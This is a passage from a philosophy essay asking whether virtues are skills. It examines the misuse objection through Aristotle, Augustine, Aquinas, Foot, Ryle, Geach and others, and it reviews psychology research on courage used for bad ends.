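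Wolt (2022) argues in *Phronêsis and Kalokagathia in Eudemian Ethics VIII.3* that all of Book VIII is a collection of fragments. He thinks this is especially clear in the first chapter, because its opening sentence neither introduces a new topic nor continues the previous book.

Wolt's view would also rule out one way of repairing the argument. Kenny points out that one of the shared books (Book V of the *Eudemian Ethics* and Book VI of the *Nicomachean*) says that practical wisdom and virtue of character each require the other. If so, no wise person has corrupt appetites, and the puzzle disappears. But Wolt thinks that this account of practical wisdom belongs only to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and that a later editor put it into the *Eudemian*, where Aristotle treats the two as separable to some degree. If he is right, we can't use the shared book to fill the gap, and the conclusion depends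 on the doubtful argument about appetite. It is also not obvious how the two could be separable if people are always wise and good at the same time.

### Augustine and Aquinas on bad use

About seven centuries later, Augustine gave a different sort of reason why no one can misuse a virtue. In *De libero arbitrio* (*On Free Choice*), he discusses whether God should have given people free will, since they use it to sin. Evodius, the other speaker in the dialogue, suggests that free will should have been like justice, which no one can use wrongly. Augustine answers that many good things can be misused. People do cruel things with their hands and look lustfully with their eyes, but we still think it is good to have hands and eyes.

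He then ranks goods by how much a good life depends on them. Bodily beauty is among the least goods, because we can live rightly without it. The powers of the soul, including free will, are middle goods, because we can misuse them but cannot live rightly without them. The virtues are great goods, and the only goods that no one can use badly.

One of Augustine's reasons is that right reason is present in every virtue, including courage, and no one can use right reason wrongly. By "right reason" he must mean being right about what to aim at as well as reasoning accurately, since a poisoner can calculate a dose without a mistake.

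Augustine's other reason is that the work of virtue is to use well the things that we could also use badly, and no one uses something badly by using it well. This is close to a tautology, but it explains why he does not treat virtue as one more tool alongside hands, eyes and free will. For him, having a virtue means using those things well.

Evodius wonders how free will can be one of the things we use when it is what does the using. Augustine replies that the will can use itself, just as we can remember that we have a memory. This leaves open why the will can't also use courage badly. Augustine returned to the subject in a later work, in a chapter titled *All Will is Either Good, and Then It Loves Righteousness, or Evil*. He says there that a bad man may misuse a will that is free to turn either way, but that no one can misuse a good will. So the will's goodness protects against misuse.

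According to *Definition of Virtue*, the standard medieval definition of virtue, with its clause "which no one uses badly", is largely a compressed version of this part of *On Free Choice*. In *The Essence of a Virtue*, Aquinas explains that the clause separates virtue from habits that can lead to good or bad acts, as an opinion can be true or false. Vices are the habits that always lead to bad acts. People need habits such as virtue, he says, because a natural power has only one kind of act, but a rational power is open to many, and a habit fixes it to one. Aristotle had said that desire or choice settles whether a doctor uses the two-way power of medicine to heal or to harm. For Aquinas, virtue is a lasting disposition to settle such things well.

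Aquinas distinguishes between using a virtue badly as an *object* and using it badly as the *source* of an act. An honest accountant who grows smug about her honesty and starts to despise her colleagues uses it badly only as an object, because her honesty does not make her smug. The distinction could also cover a swindler who gets an honest friend to pass on a false story in good faith. The swindler exploits his friend's honesty, but the friend does nothing dishonest.

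In one sense, a skill also seems unable to be the source of bad acts. In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, another part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that craftsmen sometimes use their art badly. He replies that a bad object is contrary to the craftsman's art and not a work of it, just as a lie is contrary to the liar's knowledge of the truth. But art still falls short of virtue, because it gives a person only the ability to do good work, whereas virtue also makes the person use that ability well. A habit can do this only if it shapes desire, because the will puts all our other powers and habits to use. We can judge a geometer's proof or a craftsman's work without knowing whether he was cheerful or angry when he made it. But the craftsman also needs justice if he is to work reliably.

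Just before he discusses willing error, Aristotle makes the puzzling remark that skill can have an excellence but practical wisdom cannot. Aquinas takes this excellence to be moral virtue, which a skilled person needs in order to use the skill well. Practical wisdom already presupposes right desire, so it needs nothing further to direct it. He explains Aristotle's point about willing error in the same way. What matters in a skill is whether the product is good, and a craftsman who spoils a pot on purpose could have made a good one. But "uprightness of will", he writes, is part of the nature of practical wisdom, so someone who does wrong knowingly goes against it more than someone who does so unknowingly.

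Aquinas argues for the premise most directly in *On the Virtues in General*. A virtue perfects a power, he says, and a perfect source of good acts cannot also be a source of bad ones. One might object that medicine seems an excellent source of cures even though it can also kill. Aquinas could reply that medicine is only part of the source of a cure, since the doctor also has to want to cure people. This is a good reply if virtue must be the *whole* source of a good act, including the desire, but someone who thinks that justice is only an ability will not accept that condition.

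### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

All these arguments depend, in one way or another, on the assumption that virtue includes right desire. Aristotle puts the wish for what is just into his definition of justice, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* he takes it for granted that no one can use justice as injustice. Augustine says that good use is the work of virtue, and Aquinas makes right desire part of practical wisdom. These arguments don't show that Socrates was wrong if he was serious in the *Hippias Minor* when he treated justice as a power or a kind of knowledge.

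But the assumption may still be true, and some evidence for it has nothing to do with misuse. A man might repay every small loan in full and on time so that someone will trust him with a large one, which he plans to steal. His creditors would have no complaints, but most of us would not call him just, even before the theft. Aristotle similarly says that a man who returns a deposit unwillingly and out of fear does what is just only incidentally.

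Echeñique (2018), in *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills*, finds a general principle of this sort in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. According to Echeñique, the goodness of a grammatical sentence or a healthy body is in the thing itself, even if it came about by chance. But an act is done justly only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging disposition. If acting from justice requires this, someone who cheated from justice would have to choose the cheating for its own sake, as a just act. He could do this if he mistakenly thought the cheating was fair, but not if he knew it was unjust.

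So there are good reasons to think that justice includes right desire, and if it does, no one knowingly acts unjustly from justice. To conclude that justice isn't a skill, we would also have to show that no skill includes a desire for its proper end. The *Eudemian Ethics* makes this harder, because Aristotle ends the chapter by describing practical wisdom as a kind of cognition that no one can misuse. If there is such a kind, Socrates could reply that knowledge of justice belongs to it, and that deliberate misspelling shows only that knowledge of spelling does not. A defender of the virtue-as-skill thesis could likewise reply that justice is a kind of skill that no one can misuse.

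The argument about opposites has another gap, which is easy to miss when the example is justice. Aristotle says that justice in the broad sense is complete virtue in relation to our neighbour, so if no one can use justice as injustice, no one can use it to wrong other people. But the opposite of courage is cowardice. A robber who keeps his nerve in a gunfight is not using courage as cowardice, so the argument does not rule out that his courage is a virtue. To rule this out, Aristotle would need to add that no one can be truly courageous without practical wisdom, and Augustine would need his claim that right reason is present in every virtue.

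## Deliberate mistakes as a test of skill and of character

Aristotle and Aquinas argued from what virtue is, but Philippa Foot, an Oxford philosopher who did much to revive interest in the virtues, argued from the excuses people give. In her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978), she imagines someone who misspells a word on purpose, perhaps to illustrate a point on a blackboard. If a pupil then doubts the writer's spelling, "I did it deliberately" is a complete answer. According to the summary of *Virtues and Vices* by monkemanx (2026), the same words seem to cast very serious doubt on a person's virtue when they come from someone who has acted unjustly, uncharitably or like a coward.

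Aristotle had also used the example of misspelling, but he asked his readers to grant that no one can use justice as injustice. Foot starts from how we respond to an accusation, which is easier to check. A man who reads a friend's private letter aloud at a party can defend himself by saying that he didn't know it was private, but not by saying that he knew.

The argument needs only the claim that intention is no defence against a charge of lacking virtue. Aristotle goes further and thinks that intention makes matters worse. His claim is harder to apply because it requires comparing deliberate injustice with accidental injustice, and clear examples of accidental injustice are hard to find. A judge misled by forged documents, for example, is not unjust at all.

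"I did it deliberately" does sometimes defend a person's kindness. Suppose a friend tells you the night before your speech that it is dull, and you are hurt. She can say that she deliberately told you while you still had time to change it. This defends her by showing that the remark was not unkind. Similarly, a chess player who gives up her queen to force checkmate can say that she did it on purpose, and that what looked like a blunder was a good move. Foot's contrast concerns acts that really are bad by the relevant standard, such as throwing a game or hurting someone for fun. In those cases, having acted deliberately defends the player's skill but not the other person's kindness.

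The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) connects this with Foot's view that a virtue is a disposition of the will, so that we judge people's character mainly by what they intend. But she doesn't think good intentions are enough. Someone who never bothered to learn basic first aid may want to help an injured stranger but be unable to. This ignorance counts against their charity, because a charitable person would have taken the trouble to learn. Similarly, "it was an accident" is not a good excuse when the accident happened because the person didn't care enough to prevent it.

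### Ryle on learning to care

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar view by thinking about education. Myers (2009), in *Repertoires and abilities*, reports an example from Ryle's "Can Virtue Be Taught?" (1972). A surgeon's training does not prevent him from killing patients on the operating table, and even equips him to do so more efficiently. Similarly, learning to play a game does not ensure that someone will play to win. In each case the training gives a person an ability but does not determine what they will want to do with it.

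In the 1940s, Ryle took virtue to be a kind of knowing how, as Dougherty (2020) shows in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*. By 1958 he thought that moral knowledge also requires caring about right and wrong, whereas technical knowledge requires no such caring. A tennis coach may also teach a pupil to enjoy the game, for example, but the pupil could have learned to play without learning to enjoy it. In the 1972 paper, Ryle concluded that virtue is not really knowledge. Someone who learns to be honourable becomes honourable, and comes to know anything only as a result.

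Ryle supports his claim that people learn to care by pointing out that our parents reprimanded some conduct in a different tone from the one they used for forgetfulness and blunders. A child can hear the difference between "you've spilt it again" and "you did that to make her cry". This suggests that philosophers didn't just invent Foot's contrast, since children meet it long before they have any theory of virtue. But the difference in tone doesn't show whether the parents are responding to a lack of virtue or just to an act they want to stop.

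Dougherty finds a tension in the 1972 paper. Ryle ridicules the idea that intellect, will and feelings are separate departments and that only the intellect can learn or know. This seems to imply that caring can itself be a way of knowing, yet he denies that it is one. In 1958, however, he held that moral knowledge includes caring and is still knowledge. If that is possible, we can't infer that virtue is not knowledge just because it includes caring. Ryle would still deny that virtue is a skill, since even in 1958 he said that learning to love or admire something is not acquiring a skill.

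### Half-hearted tennis and half-hearted rescue

Gary Watson (2004) applies the same test to withheld effort by contrasting a listless tennis match with a listless rescue. He says that only wholehearted performances fully display a skill, whereas judgements of character also concern a person's purposes, cares and commitments. As Stichter notes, a mediocre match might come from an average player doing her best or from an expert who can't be bothered.

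Suppose two people wade into a river to reach a drowning boy, and both turn back when the water reaches their chests. One can barely swim and has gone as far as he can. The other is a strong swimmer who turns back because she doesn't feel like getting any colder. If we wanted to know how well she swims, she could excuse her performance by saying that she wasn't really trying. But if someone doubted her compassion, she would be admitting the fault by saying the same thing.

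The strong swimmer has not made a deliberate mistake, because she isn't trying to let the boy drown. She would like him to live, but she doesn't want it enough. Watson's example is about how much a person cares, while the example of deliberate cruelty is about wanting the wrong thing. Foot recognises the first kind of failure too, since she thinks people with good intentions can fall short of virtue when their heart is not in what they do.

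However, lack of effort counts against a virtue only when the situation calls for effort. We learn very little about someone's kindness from a half-hearted attempt to choose a birthday card, and a generous person can walk past a collecting tin without giving. A weak effort also isn't always half-hearted. A lifeguard who has already pulled six people out of the sea may be slow to reach the seventh because she is exhausted, and her slowness is no reason to think she doesn't care.

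### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the same piece of information can have opposite effects. Suppose we watch a stranger play chess, and we think there is a 50% chance that she is an expert and a 50% chance that she is an ordinary club player. Experts make a terrible blunder in 2% of their games and club players in 20%. Then we see her blunder. The probability that she is an expert is now

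(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%.

Now we learn that she blundered on purpose. Assume that experts and club players do this equally often, and so rarely that we could ignore it in the first calculation. A deliberate blunder is then equally likely from either, so it is no evidence of her ability either way, and the probability that she is an expert goes back to 50%.

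Next, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new colleague is kind. In any given meeting, kind people say something hurtful 2% of the time and unkind people 20% of the time. If the colleague says something hurtful, the probability that he is kind falls to about 9%, by the same calculation. This time we also need to know how many of these remarks are accidents. Suppose that kind people make a hurtful remark by accident in 1% of meetings and on purpose in 1%, while unkind people do so by accident in 1% and on purpose in 19%. The probability that he is kind is then 50% if the remark was an accident and 5% if it was deliberate.

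| What we know | Chance the player is an expert | Chance the colleague is kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| There was a blunder, or a hurtful remark | 9% | 9% |
| It was an accident | 9% | 50% |
| It was deliberate | 50% | 5% |

A deliberate mistake can be evidence for or against skill, depending on whether strong or weak players are more likely to make one. If experts throw games three times as often as club players, because gamblers prefer to bribe strong players, a deliberate blunder raises the probability that the player is an expert to 75%. If club players throw games three times as often as experts, perhaps to get home early, it lowers that probability to 25%.

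An accident can also be a weaker excuse than it appears in the table. Unkind people may take less trouble to find out what upsets others, as we would expect from Foot's point about first aid. If they hurt people by accident three times as often as kind people do, learning that the remark was an accident raises the probability of kindness to only 25%.

### Is deliberate cruelty only evidence?

The misuse objection works only if deliberate wrongdoing is part of what it is to lack a virtue. If deliberate cruelty were only evidence of unkindness, skill and virtue would differ only statistically, depending on who happens to lose games on purpose and who happens to be cruel.

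Imagine two chess players who do equally well whenever they try to win, but one of them deliberately loses a tenth of her games for money. The two are still equally skilled. Now imagine two colleagues who are equally warm and tactful when they mean well, but one of them spends every tenth day thinking up remarks that will hurt people. That colleague is less kind than the other. His cruel days are part of what makes him less kind, rather than evidence of some further fact about his kindness, just as a missed day is part of what makes a pupil's attendance imperfect.

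Stichter points out that an expert who too often doesn't try will start to lose her expertise. The two cases still differ, however. The player who throws games would lose her skill only through lack of practice, so she could keep it by practising in private. The colleague could not keep up his kindness that way between insults.

Ryle's 1958 essay on forgetting the difference between right and wrong supports this distinction between skill and character. *An Inculcated Caring* (2022) quotes his remark that becoming rusty in Latin is "a diminution of my equipment", whereas someone who becomes less conscientious is a somewhat changed person. A player who loses a game on purpose still has all her skill. Deliberate cruelty calls into question what a person cares about, and caring about the right things is part of what a virtue is.

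A single deliberate cruelty doesn't necessarily prove a person unkind. In the worked example, we assumed that kind people say something hurtful on purpose in 1% of meetings. If we had put the figure at zero, a single deliberate insult would have proved that the colleague was not kind. The choice of figure depends on what we are willing to count as kindness, so we can't get it from the calculation.

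One good reason not to choose zero is that virtue comes in degrees. Another comes from Foot's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the onset of depression may cause someone to fail where an equally virtuous person in easier circumstances would succeed. Equally virtuous people can then have different records. We also judge lapses against what we already know. If years of friendship have made us 99% sure that someone is kind, then on the figures above, one deliberately hurtful remark lowers our confidence only to about 84%. A second, if independent of the first, lowers it to about 22%.

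A lapse may not make a person less kind than they were before. It may only reveal a limit that their kindness always had, and some people become kinder because they are ashamed of what they did. So it is better to test a virtue by comparing two people who are otherwise alike than by asking whether one person has less of it after a lapse. The one who is readier to be cruel on purpose is less kind, but a player who is readier to lose on purpose is not less skilled. This version of the argument is consistent with good people having lapses, and it still distinguishes virtue from skill.

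Whether someone has had a single lapse also depends on more than the number of acts. A man who snaps at his brother at a funeral has had a bad moment. But if he spends a month planning to humiliate his brother at a wedding, he has been unkind for a month, even though the act takes only a minute.

### Zagzebski on contraries and value

So far, "not kind" has covered both people who are indifferent to others and people who enjoy hurting them. Zagzebski thinks the difference between them points to another contrast between virtue and skill. A vice is the *contrary* of a virtue, meaning that no one can have both but someone can have neither. Small children, for example, have not yet acquired either. In her view, a skill has no contrary, because the only candidate is the lack of the skill, and a vice is more than the lack of a virtue. If Aristotle is right that each virtue lies between two opposite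 vices, the contrast is even sharper, since a skill clearly doesn't have two contraries.

This helps explain what is special about deliberate cruelty. A colleague who never notices when people are upset lacks kindness, but one who sets out to upset people has something of the opposite quality. By contrast, a chess master who loses a game on purpose does not show the opposite of chess skill, if there is such a thing.

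A skill may have a contrary, as a virtue has a contrary vice. A golfer who taught himself to swing badly and has practised the bad swing for ten years is worse off than a beginner, because he has to unlearn it first. He also acquired his fault by habit, as people acquire vices. Aristotle says that people become bad builders by building badly. Zagzebski could reply that the golfer still wants to hit the ball straight, whereas a cruel person wants to cause pain. This seems right, but then the difference lies in what people want, and having a contrary is not an independent reason for separating virtue from skill.

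Vice also raises a problem for people who claim only that virtue resembles skill. Annas (2023) notes that Aristotelians explain the structure of virtue by comparing it to a practical skill, but that the comparison is harder to apply to vice. Yet we tend to think that virtue and vice are more like each other than either is like other ethical states. If virtue has its structure because it resembles a skill, and vice does not resemble one, it is unclear why virtue and vice seem so similar.

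Zagzebski's other argument is that exercising a skill has no essential connection with anything valuable. On her view, a skill gets whatever value it has from the situations in which people use it, whereas a virtue is valuable in itself. A forger's steady hand, for example, might be valuable when he restores works for a museum and harmful when he makes forgeries.

James Wallace argued only that not all skills are valuable. Zagzebski rejects his argument and makes the stronger claim that *no* skill has value of its own, so if virtues do, they can't be skills. But someone who thinks that kindness is a skill will reply that this skill does have value of its own, and the example of the forger does not refute this. Zagzebski's underlying reason is that motivation does more than outward effectiveness to define a virtue, while the reverse is true of skills. Her argument about value therefore depends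 on the same claim about motives as her argument about contraries.

### Can a patient person choose to be impatient?

Robert Roberts, in "Will Power and the Virtues" (1984), thinks Foot's contrast is wrong about at least some virtues. In a passage that Stichter quotes, he agrees that an immoral action is no less immoral for being intentional. But suppose someone needs patience to act compassionately, and intentionally fails to be patient. Roberts says the intention does not excuse the failure of compassion, but it does answer the charge that the person lacks patience.

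For example, a nurse who can calmly answer the same question from a confused patient twenty times decides one evening to snap at him so that he will stop asking and she can leave on time. Another nurse snaps because she cannot bear to hear the question again. Both have treated the patient badly, but only the second seems to have run out of patience. On Roberts's view, the first still has patience and chose not to use it, just as the chess master chose not to use her skill.

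Stichter answers that virtues are concerned with motivation, so choosing not to exercise patience when morality requires it looks like a failure to be patient. The nurse may have the capacity for patience in some sense, but the virtue requires more than that. He adds that choosing to act cruelly undermines a person's claim to be kind, perhaps even more than accidental cruelty does.

The point about cruelty does not refute Roberts, who could accept it for kindness and still say that patience is different. Roberts and Stichter disagree about whether patience takes more than a capacity. Stichter has a better case if the first nurse makes the same choice every evening. No one would then call her patient. We might say that she could be patient if she wanted to, which suggests that being patient involves more than being able to keep calm.

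But a course on keeping calm would be pointless, since she can already do that. She needs to care more about the man in the bed, which supports Roberts's view that she lacks compassion. If he is right about patience, then it is at least one virtue that a person can have and deliberately not use, and Foot's test does not rule out that patience is a skill. Kindness is harder to treat this way, because someone who knows exactly how to comfort people but chooses to hurt them lacks kindness, rather than having it and not using it.

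## Can courage and self-control serve a bad end?

If Roberts is right about patience, a nurse can have a virtue and decide not to use it. The misuse objection would face a bigger problem if people could also use a virtue for a harmful purpose. This seems possible with courage and self-control, but not with justice.

A man who wants to kill his business partner for the insurance money has to cross a fourth-floor ledge at night to reach the bedroom window. He is terrified, but he keeps his hands steady and gets across. A sergeant in the army of a murderous regime holds a bridge for two days under heavy fire, sharing his water with his men and never losing his temper, while the regime deports the people of the town behind him. A fraudster works for four years as an old woman's bookkeeper. He bears her insults calmly and takes nothing until she gives him control of her savings, and then he empties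 the account.

None of the three makes a deliberate mistake or holds back effort. They seem to have courage, discipline and patience, which many people count as virtues. Anyone who holds that no virtue can serve a bad end must deny either that these men really have these qualities or that the qualities are virtues in them.

### No courage in a wicked cause

Peter Geach, a Catholic philosopher and logician, held in *The Virtues* (1977) that courage in an unworthy cause is no virtue, still less courage in an evil one. He preferred not to call facing danger for such causes "courage". On his view, the man on the ledge has only steady nerves.

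Aristotle's ethics offers some support for this. He thinks virtue and practical wisdom require each other, and Driver (2001), in *Uneasy Virtue*, points out that this commits him to the unity of the virtues, the thesis that anyone who has one virtue has them all. The killer's injustice would then show that he lacks courage. Aristotle can still explain why the killer looks brave, because he also recognises *natural virtues*, which people are born with and which do not involve practical wisdom. He says these are harmful without intelligence, just as a powerful body moving without sight falls heavily.

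The sergeant doesn't fit this scheme well. His steadiness came from years of drill and combat, so it is not a natural virtue in the sense of being inborn. Driver notes that it is unclear whether Aristotle thought adults could have natural virtue. On one interpretation, she adds, an adult who acts on pure inclination is more like a weak-willed person. But the sergeant is not weak-willed either, since he does what he has decided to do.

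The unity of the virtues also makes courage very rare. If it holds strictly, a firefighter who cheats at cards for money is not courageous, however many people he has carried out of burning buildings. Someone could avoid this result by giving up the unity thesis and judging each act by the cause it serves. But suppose two soldiers fight on opposite sides of a war, each believing his own government's account of it, and one government is lying. They do the same things in the same danger for the same reasons, yet only one of them would be courageous, and neither could tell which by examining his own conduct.

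In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre rejected the view that a person who serves a bad end cannot have real courage. He asked what it would take to re-educate a brave Nazi. The man would have to unlearn many vices and learn humility and charity almost from scratch, but he would already know how to avoid cowardice and rashness. MacIntyre thought that denying the man's courage would hide the difference between what he needed to learn and what he already had.

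Geach could reply that the reformed Nazi would not have to relearn map-reading either, and map-reading isn't a virtue. So MacIntyre's argument shows that the man keeps something useful, but not that it is a virtue. Still, someone teaching a timid recruit courage would try to give him just what the Nazi already has.

### Foot's comparison with poison

Foot thought that the murderer has courage. *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* gives her main argument, and *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a blogger's imaginary dialogue with her, quotes more of the essay. Her example is a "sordid murder", committed for gain or to get rid of an inconvenient person, despite real danger. She doubts we would be happy to call it an act of courage, but the murderer was certainly not a coward, so he lacked a second defect that another villain might have had. She adds that one defect can neutralise another, and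 cites Aquinas's remark that a blind horse is better off slow. If the man on the ledge had been a coward, he would have turned back and his partner would have lived.

This doesn't yet show that he has a virtue, since a person can lack a vice without having the opposite virtue. Foot considers saying that he has courage but that "in him courage is not a virtue". She rejects this because the same courage may help him do many innocent or good things for his family and friends, and one bad act doesn't outweigh them. Her reason depends on the rest of his life, so it works for a man who kills once and later pulls a child out of a river, but less well for a professional killer who is brave only in that work.

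Foot's solution is to compare the word "courage" with words such as "poison", "solvent" and "corrosive", which name substances by what they have the power to do. A virtue has the power to produce good actions and good desires. Arsenic is a poison, but it does not act as one everywhere. (Doctors use a compound of arsenic to treat one form of leukaemia, for example.) Similarly, courage is a virtue, but it does not act as one when a murderer uses it to kill. Foot thinks this explains why we can comfortably say the murder "took courage" but hesitate to call it "a courageous act". She says the second description is strange because courage is not having its characteristic effect, but she doesn't say it is false.

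Foot's comparison explains how we talk, but it does not protect the premise that virtues cannot serve bad ends. She says the murderer turns "his courage, which is a virtue, to bad ends", which is what the premise rules out. One could weaken the premise to say that no virtue serves a bad end *while operating as a virtue*. But then we could also say that the poisoner's medicine is not operating as medicine, and the contrast with skill would disappear.

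The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Foot differently, saying that in this essay she thinks virtue always results in good action and the fearless murderer only appears courageous. This reading is hard to reconcile with her remark about turning a virtue to bad ends, but it fits her later essay "Von Wright on Virtue" (1989) better. There she allows that we may speak of an act of courage when the evil end is distant from the action, as when someone saves his companions during an unjust war. According to the encyclopedia, she takes this to imply that courage is mastery of fear in the pursuit of *good* ends. Daring and boldness overlap with courage but are different traits, because they do not require good ends.

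On this later view, the sergeant acts courageously when he drags a wounded man off the bridge, even though he is there to protect a deportation. It is hard to say how distant the evil has to be for an act to count as courageous. A bank robber who runs back through gunfire to rescue the getaway driver may be trying to save a friend's life or the robbery, and he may not know which matters more to him.

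### Courage as a virtue that can do harm

A reader who commented on *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* argues that we may prefer Nazis to be weak and cowardly, because their cause would then be more likely to fail, without denying that a Nazi who risks his life is exercising a virtue. The blog's author replies that this view needs a different account of what is characteristic of virtues, one on which their defining feature still operates in the Nazi. Zagzebski, Roberts and Driver each offer a possible account.

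Zagzebski defines virtue as requiring both a characteristic motive and reliable success. This suggests how she can allow virtues to have bad ends and still hold that deliberate mistakes count against them. Suppose the motive of courage is to stand firm for whatever one values more than one's own safety. The sergeant has this motive and succeeds, so he is courageous even if his cause is evil. But if he ran away while believing that he ought to stay, he would show that his motive was weak, and so that he was less courageous.

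Roberts explains this by placing courage in a class he calls the virtues of willpower. As Stichter describes the view, these virtues are skills of managing one's own impulses and emotions, and they aim at self-control rather than at morally good ends. The man on the ledge might count his steps and look only at the brickwork. The bookkeeper might picture the final balance whenever he is tempted to take a little early. A mountain rescuer or someone saving for a child's education could use the same techniques. Willpower gets its moral value from supporting other virtues, such as honesty and justice, when acting on them is dangerous or unpleasant.

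James Wallace argued that virtues cannot be skills because resisting temptation, unlike playing the violin, does not require practice in overcoming technical difficulties. Roberts replies that resisting an inclination can also involve techniques. If he is right, at least one virtue, courage, is a skill and can be misused. The misuse objection might still show that justice and compassion are not skills.

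But courage may involve more than managing fear. A man who runs into a burning house to save his hat has mastered his fear, and most of us would call him reckless. Courage therefore seems to include some judgement about what is worth the danger. If this judgement has to be correct, Geach is right that the killer is not courageous. The killer is worse than the man with the hat, since he risks his life for something it would be wrong to do even in perfect safety. If the person only has to think the goal is worth the danger, the killer may be courageous, but so is the man with the hat if he thinks the hat is worth it. Ordinary usage does not clearly settle which standard is right.

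Driver goes further and rejects Aristotle's demand for practical wisdom. She argues that seeing a situation correctly is important but not necessary for virtue. She defines a moral virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. Such a trait can still do harm sometimes, just as a good vaccine makes a few people ill. On her view, courage is a virtue if it usually does more good than harm, even though it does harm in the murder on the fourth floor.

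On this definition, whether courage is a virtue depends partly on luck. If a country fought only wars of conquest, and its people had little other use for courage, their courage might do more harm than good and so not be a virtue. Whether a trait is a virtue also depends on how we describe it. The sergeant's readiness to face danger may be useful in general, while his readiness to face it whenever the regime orders him to may not be. Either way, courage is no safer from misuse than medicine, which also usually does good, and differs from it only in being a trait of character.

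### Kant's cool-headed scoundrel

Immanuel Kant begins the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and perseverance are good in many ways, but they can become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is bad. He says the same of self-control and calm reflection, although these can seem to be part of a person's inner worth and the ancients praised them unconditionally. In his view, a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous and also directly more abominable in our eyes.

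The patient bookkeeper is more dangerous than a thief who grabs a purse, because by waiting he can take the whole account. Whether he is also morally worse is a separate question. He would seem worse than the thief even if the bank blocked the transfer and the old woman lost nothing, because he had four years to reconsider and used them to prepare.

Augustine counted courage among the goods that no one can misuse, but Kant puts it with intelligence among those that people can. Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Virtue*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), distinguishes "a virtue", such as courage, from "virtue" in the singular, which is the opposite of vice and close to righteousness. He notes that Kant mainly uses the word in the singular sense. Kant can therefore hold that people can misuse courage but not virtue itself. This does not help the misuse objection much, since its target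 is the claim that particular virtues are skills.

### Why justice and kindness are harder to misuse

Von Wright explains the difference between courage and kindness by asking whose good a virtue serves. Courage, temperance and industry are *self-regarding* virtues, which essentially serve the person who has them. A courageous person has learnt not to let fear cloud his judgement. This helps him in danger, but whether it helps others depends on his attitude towards them, and a burglar's courage can do his neighbours great harm.

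Consideration, helpfulness and honesty are *other-regarding* virtues because they essentially serve other people. A considerate person has learnt not to let selfish impulses distort his view of how his actions affect others. Von Wright points out that someone could have this discipline without caring about the people affected, but we would not call him considerate. We would call a burglar brave, however, whether or not he cared about other people.

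Foot's account of virtues as correctives suggests a further explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that courage and temperance correct our tendency to excessive fear and appetite, while justice and charity make up for our lack of attachment to other people's rights and well-being. Fear can hold back a murderer as well as a rescuer, so removing it can help either, but concern for other people's rights gives a person a reason not to murder.

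People can use something very like justice for a bad end. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that a band of robbers could not achieve anything if its members wronged one another. Robbers who divide the loot fairly, keep their promises to each other and never inform on a friend are better at robbery as a result. Kindness can also lead people to do wrong. A mother might burn her son's bloodstained clothes because she cannot bear to see him suffer in prison, and so deprive his victim's family of the truth.

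In both examples, the justice or kindness is incomplete, and extending it to more people tends to remove the bad end. If the robbers treated everyone as fairly as they treat each other, they would have to stop robbing people. If the mother cared as much about the victim's family as about her son, she would have a strong reason to keep the clothes. Extending courage to more dangers does not have this effect. If the man on the ledge became braver in every kind of danger, he would still be willing to kill his partner.

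Kindness passes this test less clearly than justice. Someone who cares about everyone might still embezzle from a rich employer to pay for strangers' operations. Foot says that a person whose charity is limited only by justice is "not less than perfect in charity", so refusing to embezzle would not make him less charitable. But this does not show that the embezzler acted from anything other than charity. The claim that no one can be *cruel* out of kindness is much easier to believe than the claim that no one can *wrong* anyone out of kindness. Conversely, a landlord who evicts a sick tenant may be giving everyone what they are owed, though he is not being kind.

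### What people call brave

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the comedian Bill Maher said on American television that staying in an aeroplane as it hits a building is not cowardly. Advertisers left his programme, and the network later cancelled it. Maher had said no more about the hijackers than Foot says about her murderer, but many people heard his remark as praise. Psychologists who study courage therefore distinguish *process courage*, a person's willingness to take a risk for a goal that seems worthwhile, from *accolade courage*, the praise observers give when they call an act courageous.

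In *Is courage always a virtue?* (2015), Pury and colleagues looked for process courage in people whose goals society condemns. They define "bad courage" as voluntarily taking a personal risk for a goal that one believes is noble but society views as wrong. They collected 20 public statements, 12 made before or during a suicide attempt and eight made before or during a terrorist attack or spree killing. They coded each for signs of choice, personal risk and a valued goal. Choice appeared in 75% of the statements, risk in 50% and a valued goal in 80%. All three appeared in eight statements (40%).

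The researchers concluded that bad courage does occur. Their evidence shows that some people describe their own acts in terms that match a definition of courage, but not whether others would call those acts courageous. The combined figures are also hard to apply to the brave murderer, because attempting suicide is very different from killing other people. The definition covers the sergeant only if he believes in the regime, and it does not cover the man on the ledge, who knows there is nothing noble about insurance money.

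In a later experiment, members of the same research group did ask observers, and got complete answers from 300 American undergraduates and 1,243 people recruited online. Each participant read about either Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic champion who came out publicly as a transgender woman, or Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky who went to jail after refusing to issue marriage licences when same-sex marriage became legal. Participants then rated how courageous, risky and valuable the woman's action was. In both groups, and for both women, people who valued the action more also rated it much more courageous. Perceived risk made less difference, and in some analyses no significant difference.

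This suggests that people are reluctant to call an act courageous when they disapprove of it, as Geach would expect. But the study measured value with questions about whether the woman had "acted admirably" and "done the right thing", and someone who uses "courageous" as praise is likely to answer these and the question about courage similarly. The study also concerned two public figures whose actions divided Americans politically, not a murder that everyone condemns.

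*Dual-process model of courage*, a review of the research, reports that psychologists often require a courageous act to have a noble purpose, but many people describe as courageous things they did only for their own benefit, such as riding a roller coaster. A harmless goal may therefore be enough for people to call an act courageous, even if a harmful one is not.

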